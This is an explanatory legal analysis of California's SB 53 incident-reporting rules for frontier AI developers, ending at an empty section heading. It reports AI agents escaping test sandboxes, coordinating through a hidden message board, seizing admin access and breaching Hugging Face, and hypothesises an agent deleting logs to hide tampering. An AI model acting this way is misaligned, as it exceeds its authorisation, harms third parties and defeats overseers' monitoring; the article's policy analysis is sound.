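# California's 24-hour notice for AI incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury

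## What is SB 53, and what does it ask AI developers to report?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which the industry calls "frontier" models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, except for some provisions that, according to the National Law Review, start a year later. The law requires developers to report certain serious incidents involving their models to the authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

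Several US states had considered bills on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and SB 53 was the first to become law. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, trace it to Newsom's veto of a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Critics had objected to that bill's new liability for harms, its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, and its identity checks on cloud computing customers. SB 53 contains none of these and relies mostly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, uses its title to describe this approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

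On that account, incident reports are mainly evidence for future policy, but the Legislature also had a more immediate use in mind. In the bill's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lawmakers wrote that public authorities need to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" so that they can respond. A report that arrives two weeks after an incident may be useless to someone trying to prevent a death, even if it is still good evidence for policy.

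### Which companies the law covers

SB 53 applies to developers based on how much computing they use to train a model. Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learns from a broad set of data and can adapt to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing. The law can therefore cover a company while its model is still in training.

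A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's heavier duties apply to large developers. They must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. Frontier developers of any size must publish basic information about each new frontier model they release. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

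Every frontier developer must report incidents. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe this as a duty of large developers, but the code does not limit it to them. The Attorney General may seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only from a large frontier developer, so a smaller one that failed to report would break the law without facing that fine.

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that outside analysts put only a few models above California's threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably cross it soon. The safety requirements of the European Union's AI Act begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI evaluation group METR.

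Computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, since better methods can produce a capable model with less of it. The law therefore requires an annual review. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. Until the Legislature changes the figures, a developer whose models all fall below 10^26 operations has no duty to report anything, though the law encourages reports about smaller models.

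### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Much of the reporting duty depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines more narrowly than everyday speech does. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storage, use or release of a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so an event that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 would exceed the threshold. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count.

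The harm must also arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
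- evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons item covers a model that gives knowledgeable help to a human attacker, while the item on cyberattacks and the listed crimes covers a model only if it acts more or less alone. An attack in which a criminal used a model to write malicious code and supervised each step would seem to fall outside the second item, however large the damage.

The term also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that the model outputs, if anyone could find it in substantially similar form in a source other than a foundation model. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is risk of harm involving a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

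### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", and the code recognizes four kinds:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out), that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
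4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and try to remove the safeguards the developer built into it. The theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident of the first kind only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. That harm might happen months later, or in a place where the developer would never hear of it.

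SB 53 does not define "loss of control". People who work on AI safety generally use the phrase to mean that a model is acting in ways its developer or operators can no longer direct, correct or stop. The extreme case is a model that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there. It is less clear whether the phrase covers an AI agent that exceeds its instructions for an hour before an engineer notices and shuts it down. The code leaves that judgment to the developer, at least initially. Either way, loss of control counts under this heading only if it causes death or bodily injury.

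Deception is the only ground for a report that doesn't require harm. A model that falsified the records its developer used to monitor it might qualify, if the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers often build artificial scenarios to test whether a model will deceive them, so the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without that exception, a company that tested thoroughly for deception would have more to report than one that didn't test for it.

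Singer and Phillips-Robins call this a "high bar", well above the one in earlier drafts of the bill. They expect it to make compliance easier for companies, but warn that governments may learn less that would help them deal with future harms. When OpenAI's agents later broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, in July 2026, the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). As of 18 November 2026, wider reporting was still only a recommendation (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

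The same term is broader in the law's whistleblower provisions. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that there it applies to any foundation model and covers theft of model weights even if the theft causes only property damage or loss.

### The deadlines and the state's reporting portal

Section 22757.13 sets two reporting deadlines. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from the incident has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction.

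Cal OES is California's lead homeland security agency. Its usual work is responding to emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes, but its tasks also include protecting against cyberattacks. It relies on a unit called the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) for that protection, and the unit also runs the SB 53 reporting portal.

*Government Code section 8586.5*, as published by Public.Law, makes Cal-CSIC the hub of the state government's cybersecurity work. Its main task is to reduce the likelihood and severity of cyber incidents that threaten the state's economy, its critical infrastructure, or public and private computer networks. Cal OES leads the center, whose members include the California Highway Patrol, the state Attorney General's office, the Military Department, the FBI, the Secret Service and the US Department of Homeland Security. The center warns of cyberattacks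 and shares threat information with other agencies and private companies. Its Cyber Incident Response Team, staffed by the member organizations, leads the state's response to cyber threats and helps police agencies investigate them.

This background suits some critical safety incidents better than others. A cybersecurity center is familiar with problems like the theft of model weights, but not with a model helping someone make a pathogen. The section that establishes Cal-CSIC does not mention AI.

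Frontier developers and members of the public can use the portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that leads to it, lists two kinds of filing, which are reports of critical safety incidents and large developers' summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule.

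The code requires the incident report form to cover only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Cal OES may ask for more, but the statute does not require a report to give the location of any danger or identify the people at risk. A developer that learns more after filing may send an amended report.

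Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review reports from the public. Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so outsiders cannot obtain them through a records request. Starting in 2027, the public can expect a yearly account in which Cal OES gives the Legislature and the Governor anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The portal's web page has no separate entry for a 24-hour notice.

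## How does the 24-hour notice differ from the 15-day report?

Both deadlines are in subdivision (c) of section 22757.13, one paragraph after the other, but they create separate duties. Paragraph (1) requires a developer to "report" an incident to Cal OES. Paragraph (2) requires an urgent notice, in which the developer must "disclose" an imminently dangerous incident within 24 hours to an authority that suits it. The rest of the section, from the contents of the form to the rules on confidentiality, deals almost entirely with reports to Cal OES. These are the main differences under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

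| | 15-day report | Urgent notice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any critical safety incident involving one of the developer's own frontier models | A critical safety incident that puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours, apparently from discovering the risk |
| Recipient | Cal OES | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction |
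| Required content | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | None specified |
| Later updates | Optional amended report | No clear provision |
| Review | Cal OES must review it | No duty on the recipient |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the California Public Records Act | No exemption in SB 53 unless it goes to Cal OES as a report; otherwise depends on other law |
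| Onward sharing | Cal OES or the Attorney General may send it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies | No rule for other recipients |
| Annual report from 2027 | Covers the incident once Cal OES has reviewed it | Covers the incident only if Cal OES also reviews it |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | Probably the same, although the penalty section refers to a failure "to report" |

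The 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and the 24-hour deadline runs from when it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that a model has deceived it in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. On 10 March it learns that the deception hid an ongoing attack on a hospital's systems. The 15-day report is due by 16 March, but the 24-hour notice is due by 11 March. If the developer had instead learned of the attack on 20 March, after filing its report, it would still have had to give the notice by 21 March.

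Paragraph (1) covers incidents involving the developer's own frontier models, while paragraph (2) contains no such limit. Read literally, paragraph (2) could require one company to warn the police about a competitor's model, though a court would probably not read it that way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, gives the example of developers detecting that "their model helped develop a bioweapon".

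### Does the notice replace the report?

Paragraph (1) opens with "Subject to paragraph (2)". In statutes, this wording usually means that paragraph (2) controls where the two conflict, but it is unclear how much of the 15-day duty it overrides. The 24-hour notice might replace the 15-day report, so that a developer that had warned the police would not have to report to Cal OES, or the developer might have to do both.

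The analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports each reading in different places. Its synopsis gives developers 15 days to report "unless the incident presents an imminent threat", in which case they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Its comparison with a New York bill likewise treats imminent dangers as an "exception" to the 15-day deadline. But in its detailed account of incident reporting, the committee wrote that after alerting law enforcement, developers "would then still have 15 days" to report to Cal OES. Only this last passage gives the order of events, and it assumes that developers make both reports.

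The statute also fits better with requiring both filings than with letting the 24-hour notice replace the 15-day report. The 15-day duty covers "any" critical safety incident, and the two duties don't conflict, because a developer can easily tell the police one day and Cal OES another. If the notice replaced the report, Cal OES would learn of incidents that put nobody in immediate danger but might not learn of those most likely to kill someone. That would be hard to square with the Legislature's finding that timely reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Section 5 of the bill also calls for a liberal construction that serves the act's purposes.

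Requiring two filings gives the phrase "subject to" little effect, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make words redundant. The phrase still prevents a developer from excusing a late warning by saying it had 15 days. It also matters if Cal OES is the appropriate authority, because the 24-hour deadline then replaces the longer one and a single prompt filing might satisfy both paragraphs. In other cases, a developer should expect to owe both filings, and the second takes little effort because the form needs only four items.

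### What does "as required by law" mean?

The end of paragraph (2) is harder to parse. The authority must be "appropriate", which the statute qualifies with "based on the nature of that incident and as required by law". A developer could argue that "as required by law" limits the duty to cases in which some other law already requires a disclosure.

If that were right, the paragraph would do little more than put a 24-hour limit on existing duties. It would cover the bioweapon example only if another statute required a warning. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "mandates" notice in that situation, and mentioned no other statute. Section 5 of the bill also makes SB 53's duties "cumulative" with duties under other laws, which suggests that SB 53 creates duties of its own.

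The words "as required by law" more naturally relate to the choice of authority. Both they and "based on the nature of that incident" follow the word "appropriate", so both phrases seem to help identify the recipient. On this reading, if another statute names an agency for a certain kind of emergency, the developer must tell that agency. Otherwise, the nature of the incident determines which authority to tell. "As required by law" might also govern how the developer makes the disclosure, for instance by leaving privacy rules in force. On either reading, the developer still has to give notice.

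Section 22757.11 of the act defines 12 terms, including "affiliate", "deploy" and "property", but it doesn't define "imminent", "authority", "jurisdiction", "law enforcement agency" or "public safety agency", which appear in the rest of the sentence. The undefined terms presumably have their ordinary meanings, and the developer has to apply them within a day.

"With jurisdiction" is especially hard to interpret. It could refer to where the danger is, where the developer has its offices, or what subjects an agency deals with. It also may not apply to every recipient, because the notice must go to an appropriate "authority", and law enforcement and public safety agencies with jurisdiction are given as examples. Another kind of body, such as a health department, could also qualify.

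### What the notice must contain

The four items in subdivision (a) are required in the report to Cal OES, and Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes them the same way. The 24-hour notice has no such list. The developer must disclose "that incident", so it presumably has to describe what happened, but a phone call seems to be enough. The law does not require the developer to explain why the danger is imminent, identify the people at risk, or give the number of an engineer who can answer questions.

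Not requiring a form makes sense in an emergency, when the developer may know only some of the facts and paperwork would delay the warning. But without any required minimum content, a company could arguably comply with a message too vague for anyone to act on.

SB 53 has no clear rule for correcting or updating a 24-hour notice. Paragraph (3) lets a developer that learns more after "filing the initial report" file an amended one, but doesn't require it to. The word "filing" also suggests that the paragraph covers only reports to Cal OES. If a developer warned the police and realized the next day that it had named the wrong city, it would have no express duty under SB 53 to tell them.

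None of the four items required in the later report to Cal OES covers whether the developer also warned another authority, which one it chose, or when, so Cal OES would have to ask for that information.

Cal OES has to review developers' reports, though it has no deadline for doing so. A police department that receives an urgent notice, by contrast, has no duty under SB 53 to review it, acknowledge it or forward it to Cal OES. Ziosi lists the triage of AI incident information among the design choices that California has to make early in implementing the law.

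### Does the notice stay confidential?

The California Public Records Act generally gives the public a right to obtain state and local agencies' records. SB 53's exemption covers incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", but not a notice to a city police department. In section 6 of the bill, the Legislature justified the exemption by finding that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". The gap is odd because that concern is probably greatest in the first hours of an emergency.

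Older law fills much of the gap. *Government Code section 7923.600*, published by Public.Law, lets agencies withhold police intelligence information and records of complaints to, or investigations by, any state or local police agency. A police department could probably treat an urgent notice as at least one of these. According to the First Amendment Coalition's explainer on investigatory records, *California Public Records Act*, an agency's own reports and notes about alleged crimes are generally exempt.

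Another provision limits this protection. In the version that FindLaw lists as current in January 2026, it requires law enforcement agencies to make public the time, substance and location of all complaints and requests for assistance they receive, and the time and nature of their response. The main exception is for details whose release would endanger a person involved in an investigation, or the investigation's success. If an urgent notice counts as a complaint or a request for assistance, the police may have to release its substance once that danger has passed. The exception does not mention a developer's trade secrets, though other parts of the records act might protect them.

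Other local agencies offer less protection. Section 7923.600 covers a county health department's investigatory or security files only if the department compiled them for correctional, law enforcement or licensing purposes. Trying to prevent an outbreak after a warning about a pathogen does not obviously fit any of those purposes, so the department might have to rely on another exemption. A developer worried about publicity therefore has a reason to notify the police instead, even when another agency knows more about the danger.

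None of this guarantees secrecy, because Section 7923.600 lets an agency withhold records but does not itself forbid the agency to release them. Notices to federal agencies such as the FBI fall under federal records law instead.

### Sharing and the annual report

Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The permitted recipients do not include local agencies, so if a 15-day report revealed a danger in Fresno, Cal OES would have express permission to send it to the FBI but not to the Fresno police.

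Despite the omission, Cal OES may still be able to warn local police. The provision concerns "reports", so Cal OES could arguably phone a police chief with a warning without sending the document. It could also send the report to a state agency that works with local police. Cal-CSIC, the Cal OES unit that runs the portal, already shares threat information with other agencies. But an official deciding in a hurry would find no clear permission in SB 53, and a court might infer that the Legislature deliberately left local agencies off the list.

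Cal OES must also limit access to reports "related to internal use of frontier models" to staff with a specific need to know. This rule appears beside the provision on risk summaries, but its wording is broad enough to cover a report of an incident inside a developer's own systems too.

A 24-hour notice can be shared more freely than a 15-day report. SB 53's rules on transmitting reports do not bind a police department, which can pass the notice to a neighboring force, a hospital or the FBI under whatever rules govern its other information. The department does not have to consider the developer's trade secrets first or tell Cal OES.

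The annual report will cover only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If developers file a 15-day report after every urgent notice, those incidents should appear in the annual report. If the notice replaces the 15-day report, they will be missing unless Cal OES hears of them and reviews them some other way, and the annual report could understate the number of emergencies that year. Even if developers file both, Cal OES doesn't have to count the urgent notices separately.

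### When federal rules take over

Developers may eventually meet both duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Subdivision (h) allows Cal OES to designate one if its standards for incident reporting are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it does not have to require any report to California. Under subdivision (i), a developer that declares its intent to follow the document counts as complying with section 22757.13 to the extent that it follows it. A developer that declares this intent and then breaks the federal standard violates SB 53.

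Designating a federal rule could weaken the 24-hour notice. For example, a federal rule might require a report of every incident within 72 hours, which is stricter than the 15-day deadline but looser than the 24-hour one. If Cal OES judged the rule as a whole and designated it, a developer might be able to wait three days before warning anyone of an imminent danger to life. Cal OES could avoid this by designating only rules that require equally fast notice of emergencies.

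SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a contract barred a developer from discussing an incident outside the federal government, the developer might therefore have no duty to warn local police.

### Penalties for failing to give notice

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that "fails to report an incident as required by Section 22757.13", among other violations. Amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

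A developer that gives no urgent notice can probably be penalized, even though paragraph (2) requires it to "disclose" the incident rather than "report" it. The penalty section refers to the whole of section 22757.13, and the committee's synopsis uses "report" for both duties. In ordinary English, a company that discloses an incident to the police has also reported it. The developer might still argue that the difference in wording exempts it, because courts often assume that a legislature means different things by different words.

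A large developer also faces the penalty if it fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer promised in its framework to alert the authorities in an emergency and then didn't, the Attorney General might be able to seek the penalty on that ground as well.

Smaller frontier developers face no fine for failing to report, so SB 53's penalties alone give them little reason to do it. Failing to report could still have consequences, because SB 53 protects covered employees at frontier developers of any size if they tell the Attorney General about a violation, and section 5 preserves remedies under other laws.

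The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The enacted law has no correction period, and one would make little sense for a warning about an imminent death. The groups also complained that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. A developer is even less likely to know them within 24 hours, but the 24-hour notice has no prescribed content, so it is easier to give on partial information.

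### Why published summaries disagree

Several summaries of SB 53 wrongly name Cal OES as the recipient of the urgent notice. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Goodwin, says developers must report incidents to Cal OES within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the risk is imminent. *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), from McGuireWoods, and *What is California's AI safety law?*, from the think tank Brookings, also name Cal OES as the recipient for both deadlines.

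Some other summaries are incomplete. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes a single report whose deadline is "shortened to 24 hours" in an emergency. O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives only the 15-day deadline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the report and the notice go to different recipients, but its commentary mentions only law enforcement for the 24-hour notice. Mayer Brown's summary follows the statute closely and includes its reference to public safety agencies.

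The Legislature's papers contain the same confusion. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing on the amended bill, describes one reporting system "through OES" with deadlines of 15 days and 24 hours. It is a weak guide to the final text because it also reprints a statement from the bill author's office that developers would report incidents to the Attorney General.

Where a summary and the statute differ, the statute controls. A compliance team that relied on Goodwin's summary might report an urgent incident only through the state's portal, which would meet the 24-hour duty only if Cal OES was an appropriate authority for that incident. The team would be unlikely to learn of its mistake from the portal's web page, which quotes the provision on risk summaries and links to the full bill but gives neither incident deadline. The safest course for a developer is to warn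 an authority that can respond to the danger and file a report with Cal OES the same day.

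## Which dangers start the 24-hour clock?

A developer must give 24-hour notice only when a critical safety incident has occurred, the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer has discovered that risk. All three conditions come from the opening clause of paragraph (2). A company could therefore learn that its model was about to get someone killed and still have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone, if events so far did not amount to a critical safety incident.

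### Incidents that require harm

Stolen or altered model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control count only once harm has happened. In AGORA's copy of the act, the wording is "results in death or bodily injury" for weights, "harm resulting from" for catastrophic risk, and "causing death or bodily injury" for loss of control. Arnold and Llerena (2026) reach the same conclusion in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary published by the legal research group LawAI.

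For such incidents, the 24-hour notice covers harm that may continue or happen again. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use them to attack hospital computer systems. Until an attack injures someone, the theft is not a critical safety incident, even if the developer knows which hospital is next. After an injury, the developer must give 24-hour notice if it discovers that more people are in imminent danger. If the attacks have stopped and the danger has passed, it only has to file the 15-day report.

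For stolen weights and loss of control, any "bodily injury", even a minor one, is enough to make an event a critical safety incident. The 24-hour notice requires an imminent risk of death or "serious physical injury". If an out-of-control agent changed the settings on a ward's infusion pumps and one patient had a mild reaction, that reaction could make the event a critical safety incident, and the danger to the other patients would then trigger the 24-hour notice.

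"Results in" could arguably be read more broadly, as describing a type of event that leads to injury, even if nobody has been hurt yet. A duty to warn of imminent death is of limited use if someone has to be hurt first, and section 5 of the bill calls for a liberal construction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have assumed a broader reading when it gave the example of a model that had helped develop a bioweapon. A weapon that nobody has released has not yet harmed anyone, so unless the model had also deceived its developer, the narrow reading would not require a notice in the committee's example.

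The narrow reading still fits the words better. The Legislature made risk alone sufficient for deception, so it could have done the same for the other incidents, but it defined those by completed harm. Paragraph (2) still has a purpose under this reading, because attacks and accidents often continue after the first injury. The committee's example is evidence of what lawmakers expected, but a court would probably hesitate to let it override the enacted definition. SB 53 may therefore allow a developer to stay silent while a warning could still prevent every injury.

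### How much harm a catastrophic risk must cause

One kind of critical safety incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition of the incident sets no minimum amount of harm, so it is unclear whether the harm itself has to pass one of these thresholds.

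Arnold and Llerena assume that harm from a catastrophic risk must reach the law's 50-person or $1 billion threshold to count. They describe the harm required by the definition as ranging from bodily injury up to those two figures. The reasoning would be that a risk of more than 50 casualties materializes only when that many occur. Alternatively, the risk might materialize when the dangerous event begins, so that any harm from the event counts. That would explain why the Legislature wrote "harm" and not "catastrophic harm".

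The difference could matter a great deal in an emergency. A model might give expert-level help to someone who releases a pathogen, leaving five people in intensive care and hundreds more exposed. If any harm is enough, the developer must report the danger within 24 hours of discovering it. If the harm must pass a threshold, the developer has no such duty until at least 51 people are dead or seriously injured. No other part of the definition would apply, because the model did what its user wanted, nobody stole its weights, and it did not deceive its developer.

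The threshold reading stays closer to the text. The alternative would also, awkwardly, make a few thousand dollars of damage reportable if the attack might have caused $1 billion. But a developer that knew about the five patients would take a serious risk by waiting, because a court might later prefer the alternative and find that the developer had to call the health department. An unnecessary call would take little effort.

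Some incidents pass the financial threshold without threatening anyone's life. If a model acting on its own stole $2 billion, its developer would have to report the theft within 15 days but would not have to give 24-hour notice. Some threats to life, such as a chatbot user announcing a plan to shoot someone, involve no critical safety incident.

### Deception before anyone is hurt

Deception is the only kind of incident that can start the 24-hour clock before anyone is harmed. The model must deceive its own developer, not just a customer or a member of the public, and the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

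An urgent notice also requires imminent danger to a person. A catastrophic risk may not meet that requirement, because it may threaten only property, or the mass casualties it threatens may be years away. A model that hid its attempts to copy itself might show a much higher catastrophic risk without putting anyone in danger that week. The clearest case for an urgent notice would be a model that falsified its activity records to hide that it was tampering with the controls of, say, a chemical plant.

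Until someone is hurt, the duty therefore depends on whether the model deceived its developer, which has little to do with how much danger people are in. If the same model tampered with the same plant but left accurate records, there would be no critical safety incident until someone was injured.

### What makes a risk imminent

In ordinary use, "imminent" means about to happen, so the more natural test is whether someone may die or be seriously injured soon. Read literally, the word could instead describe the risk and not the death, and a risk can exist today even if the death is a year away. But that reading would make almost every continuing danger urgent, and the 15-day deadline would apply to far fewer incidents.

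The law doesn't specify how soon or how likely the harm must be for a risk to count as imminent. The word "risk" implies that the developer need not be certain, and a small chance of many deaths tonight could well be enough. If foreign spies stole a model's weights, the danger might be grave but not yet imminent. A sensible test is whether an authority would lose the chance to prevent the harm if it waited for the 15-day report.

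The incident itself must also "pose" the risk. A developer that shut down a malfunctioning model after it killed someone would not have to give 24-hour notice merely because the death was recent, but it might have to if other copies of the model were still running in the same kind of machine.

### When a developer "discovers" the danger

The clock starts when the developer "discovers" that the incident poses an imminent risk. SB 53 doesn't define "discovers", so discovery could occur at the first automated alert, when an employee understands the danger, or when the company makes a formal decision. In the following invented case, an AI agent works for a city's water utility, and its developer monitors it remotely.

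| Time | What happens | Notice due if this is "discovery" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 02:00 | Monitoring software flags gaps in the agent's activity log, but nobody reads the alert | 5 May, 02:00 |
| 4 May, 09:00 | An engineer reads the alert and finds that the agent deleted entries to hide its actions | 5 May, 09:00 |
| 5 May, 15:00 | The engineer's team learns that the agent changed the chemical dosing at a treatment plant | 6 May, 15:00 |
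| 6 May, 10:00 | The utility tells the team that the water could seriously injure people within days | 7 May, 10:00 |
| 7 May, 17:00 | The developer's safety committee decides that SB 53 applies | 8 May, 17:00 |

The events of 4 May show deception but no danger to life, so they could at most start the 15-day clock. The changed dosing is harder to classify, because an expert might see the danger at once but a software engineer might not. By 10:00 on 6 May, the team knows that people may soon be hurt. That is probably the latest defensible start for the 24-hour clock, because if the developer could wait for its committee to meet, it could postpone the deadline by postponing the meeting.

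The wording of the two deadlines supports this. The 15-day period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the 24-hour duty applies when a developer "discovers that" the incident poses an imminent risk. To discover that there is a risk, the developer has to know about it, so an unread alert is unlikely to be enough to start the clock. The developer does not have to reach a legal conclusion, though, and if it knows the facts and the danger, it should not get more time because its lawyers are still discussing the definition.

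It is less certain whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, but a developer might argue that a junior engineer's suspicion is not the company's discovery. Requiring actual knowledge also perversely gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report, because it discovers dangers later.

### The Hugging Face break-in

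In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. To see what the models could do at their best, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. It relied on isolated computing environments, called sandboxes, to keep the agents off the open internet.

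The agents got out while looking for solutions to the test, and agents working on separate tasks shared discoveries through an improvised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI research model, but agents running on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Some agents expressed doubts in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but put its goal first.

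On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter the production systems that run its live service. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Mission Local, drawing on an independent investigation by METR, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

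OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before this, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing OpenAI's internal network, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter controls and resumed the tests on 7 July. Its incident response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered, and by 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

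### Who learned of the break-in, and when

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. It described an automated campaign of more than 17,000 actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

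On 19 July, another alert at OpenAI revealed that agents were attacking the company's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably responsible. OpenAI (2026) informed the public on 21 July in a post that called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". It also notified the maker of the software its agents had exploited to escape, and other online services where the agents had used exposed credentials.

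Much less is known about what OpenAI told governments. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED doesn't name the authorities or give a date. The section of OpenAI's technical report on its initial response mentions affected companies, outside counsel, security consultants and independent researchers, but no police force or public agency. The public record therefore doesn't show whether any authority heard from OpenAI within 24 hours of 20 July, or before everyone else did.

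At a legislative hearing on 10 August, OpenAI's John Lindsay said the company had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. The institutes' names are garbled in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), an automated transcript of the hearing. Sharing technical lessons with research bodies is different from sending an emergency warning to an agency that could protect someone.

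### Similar incidents at other companies

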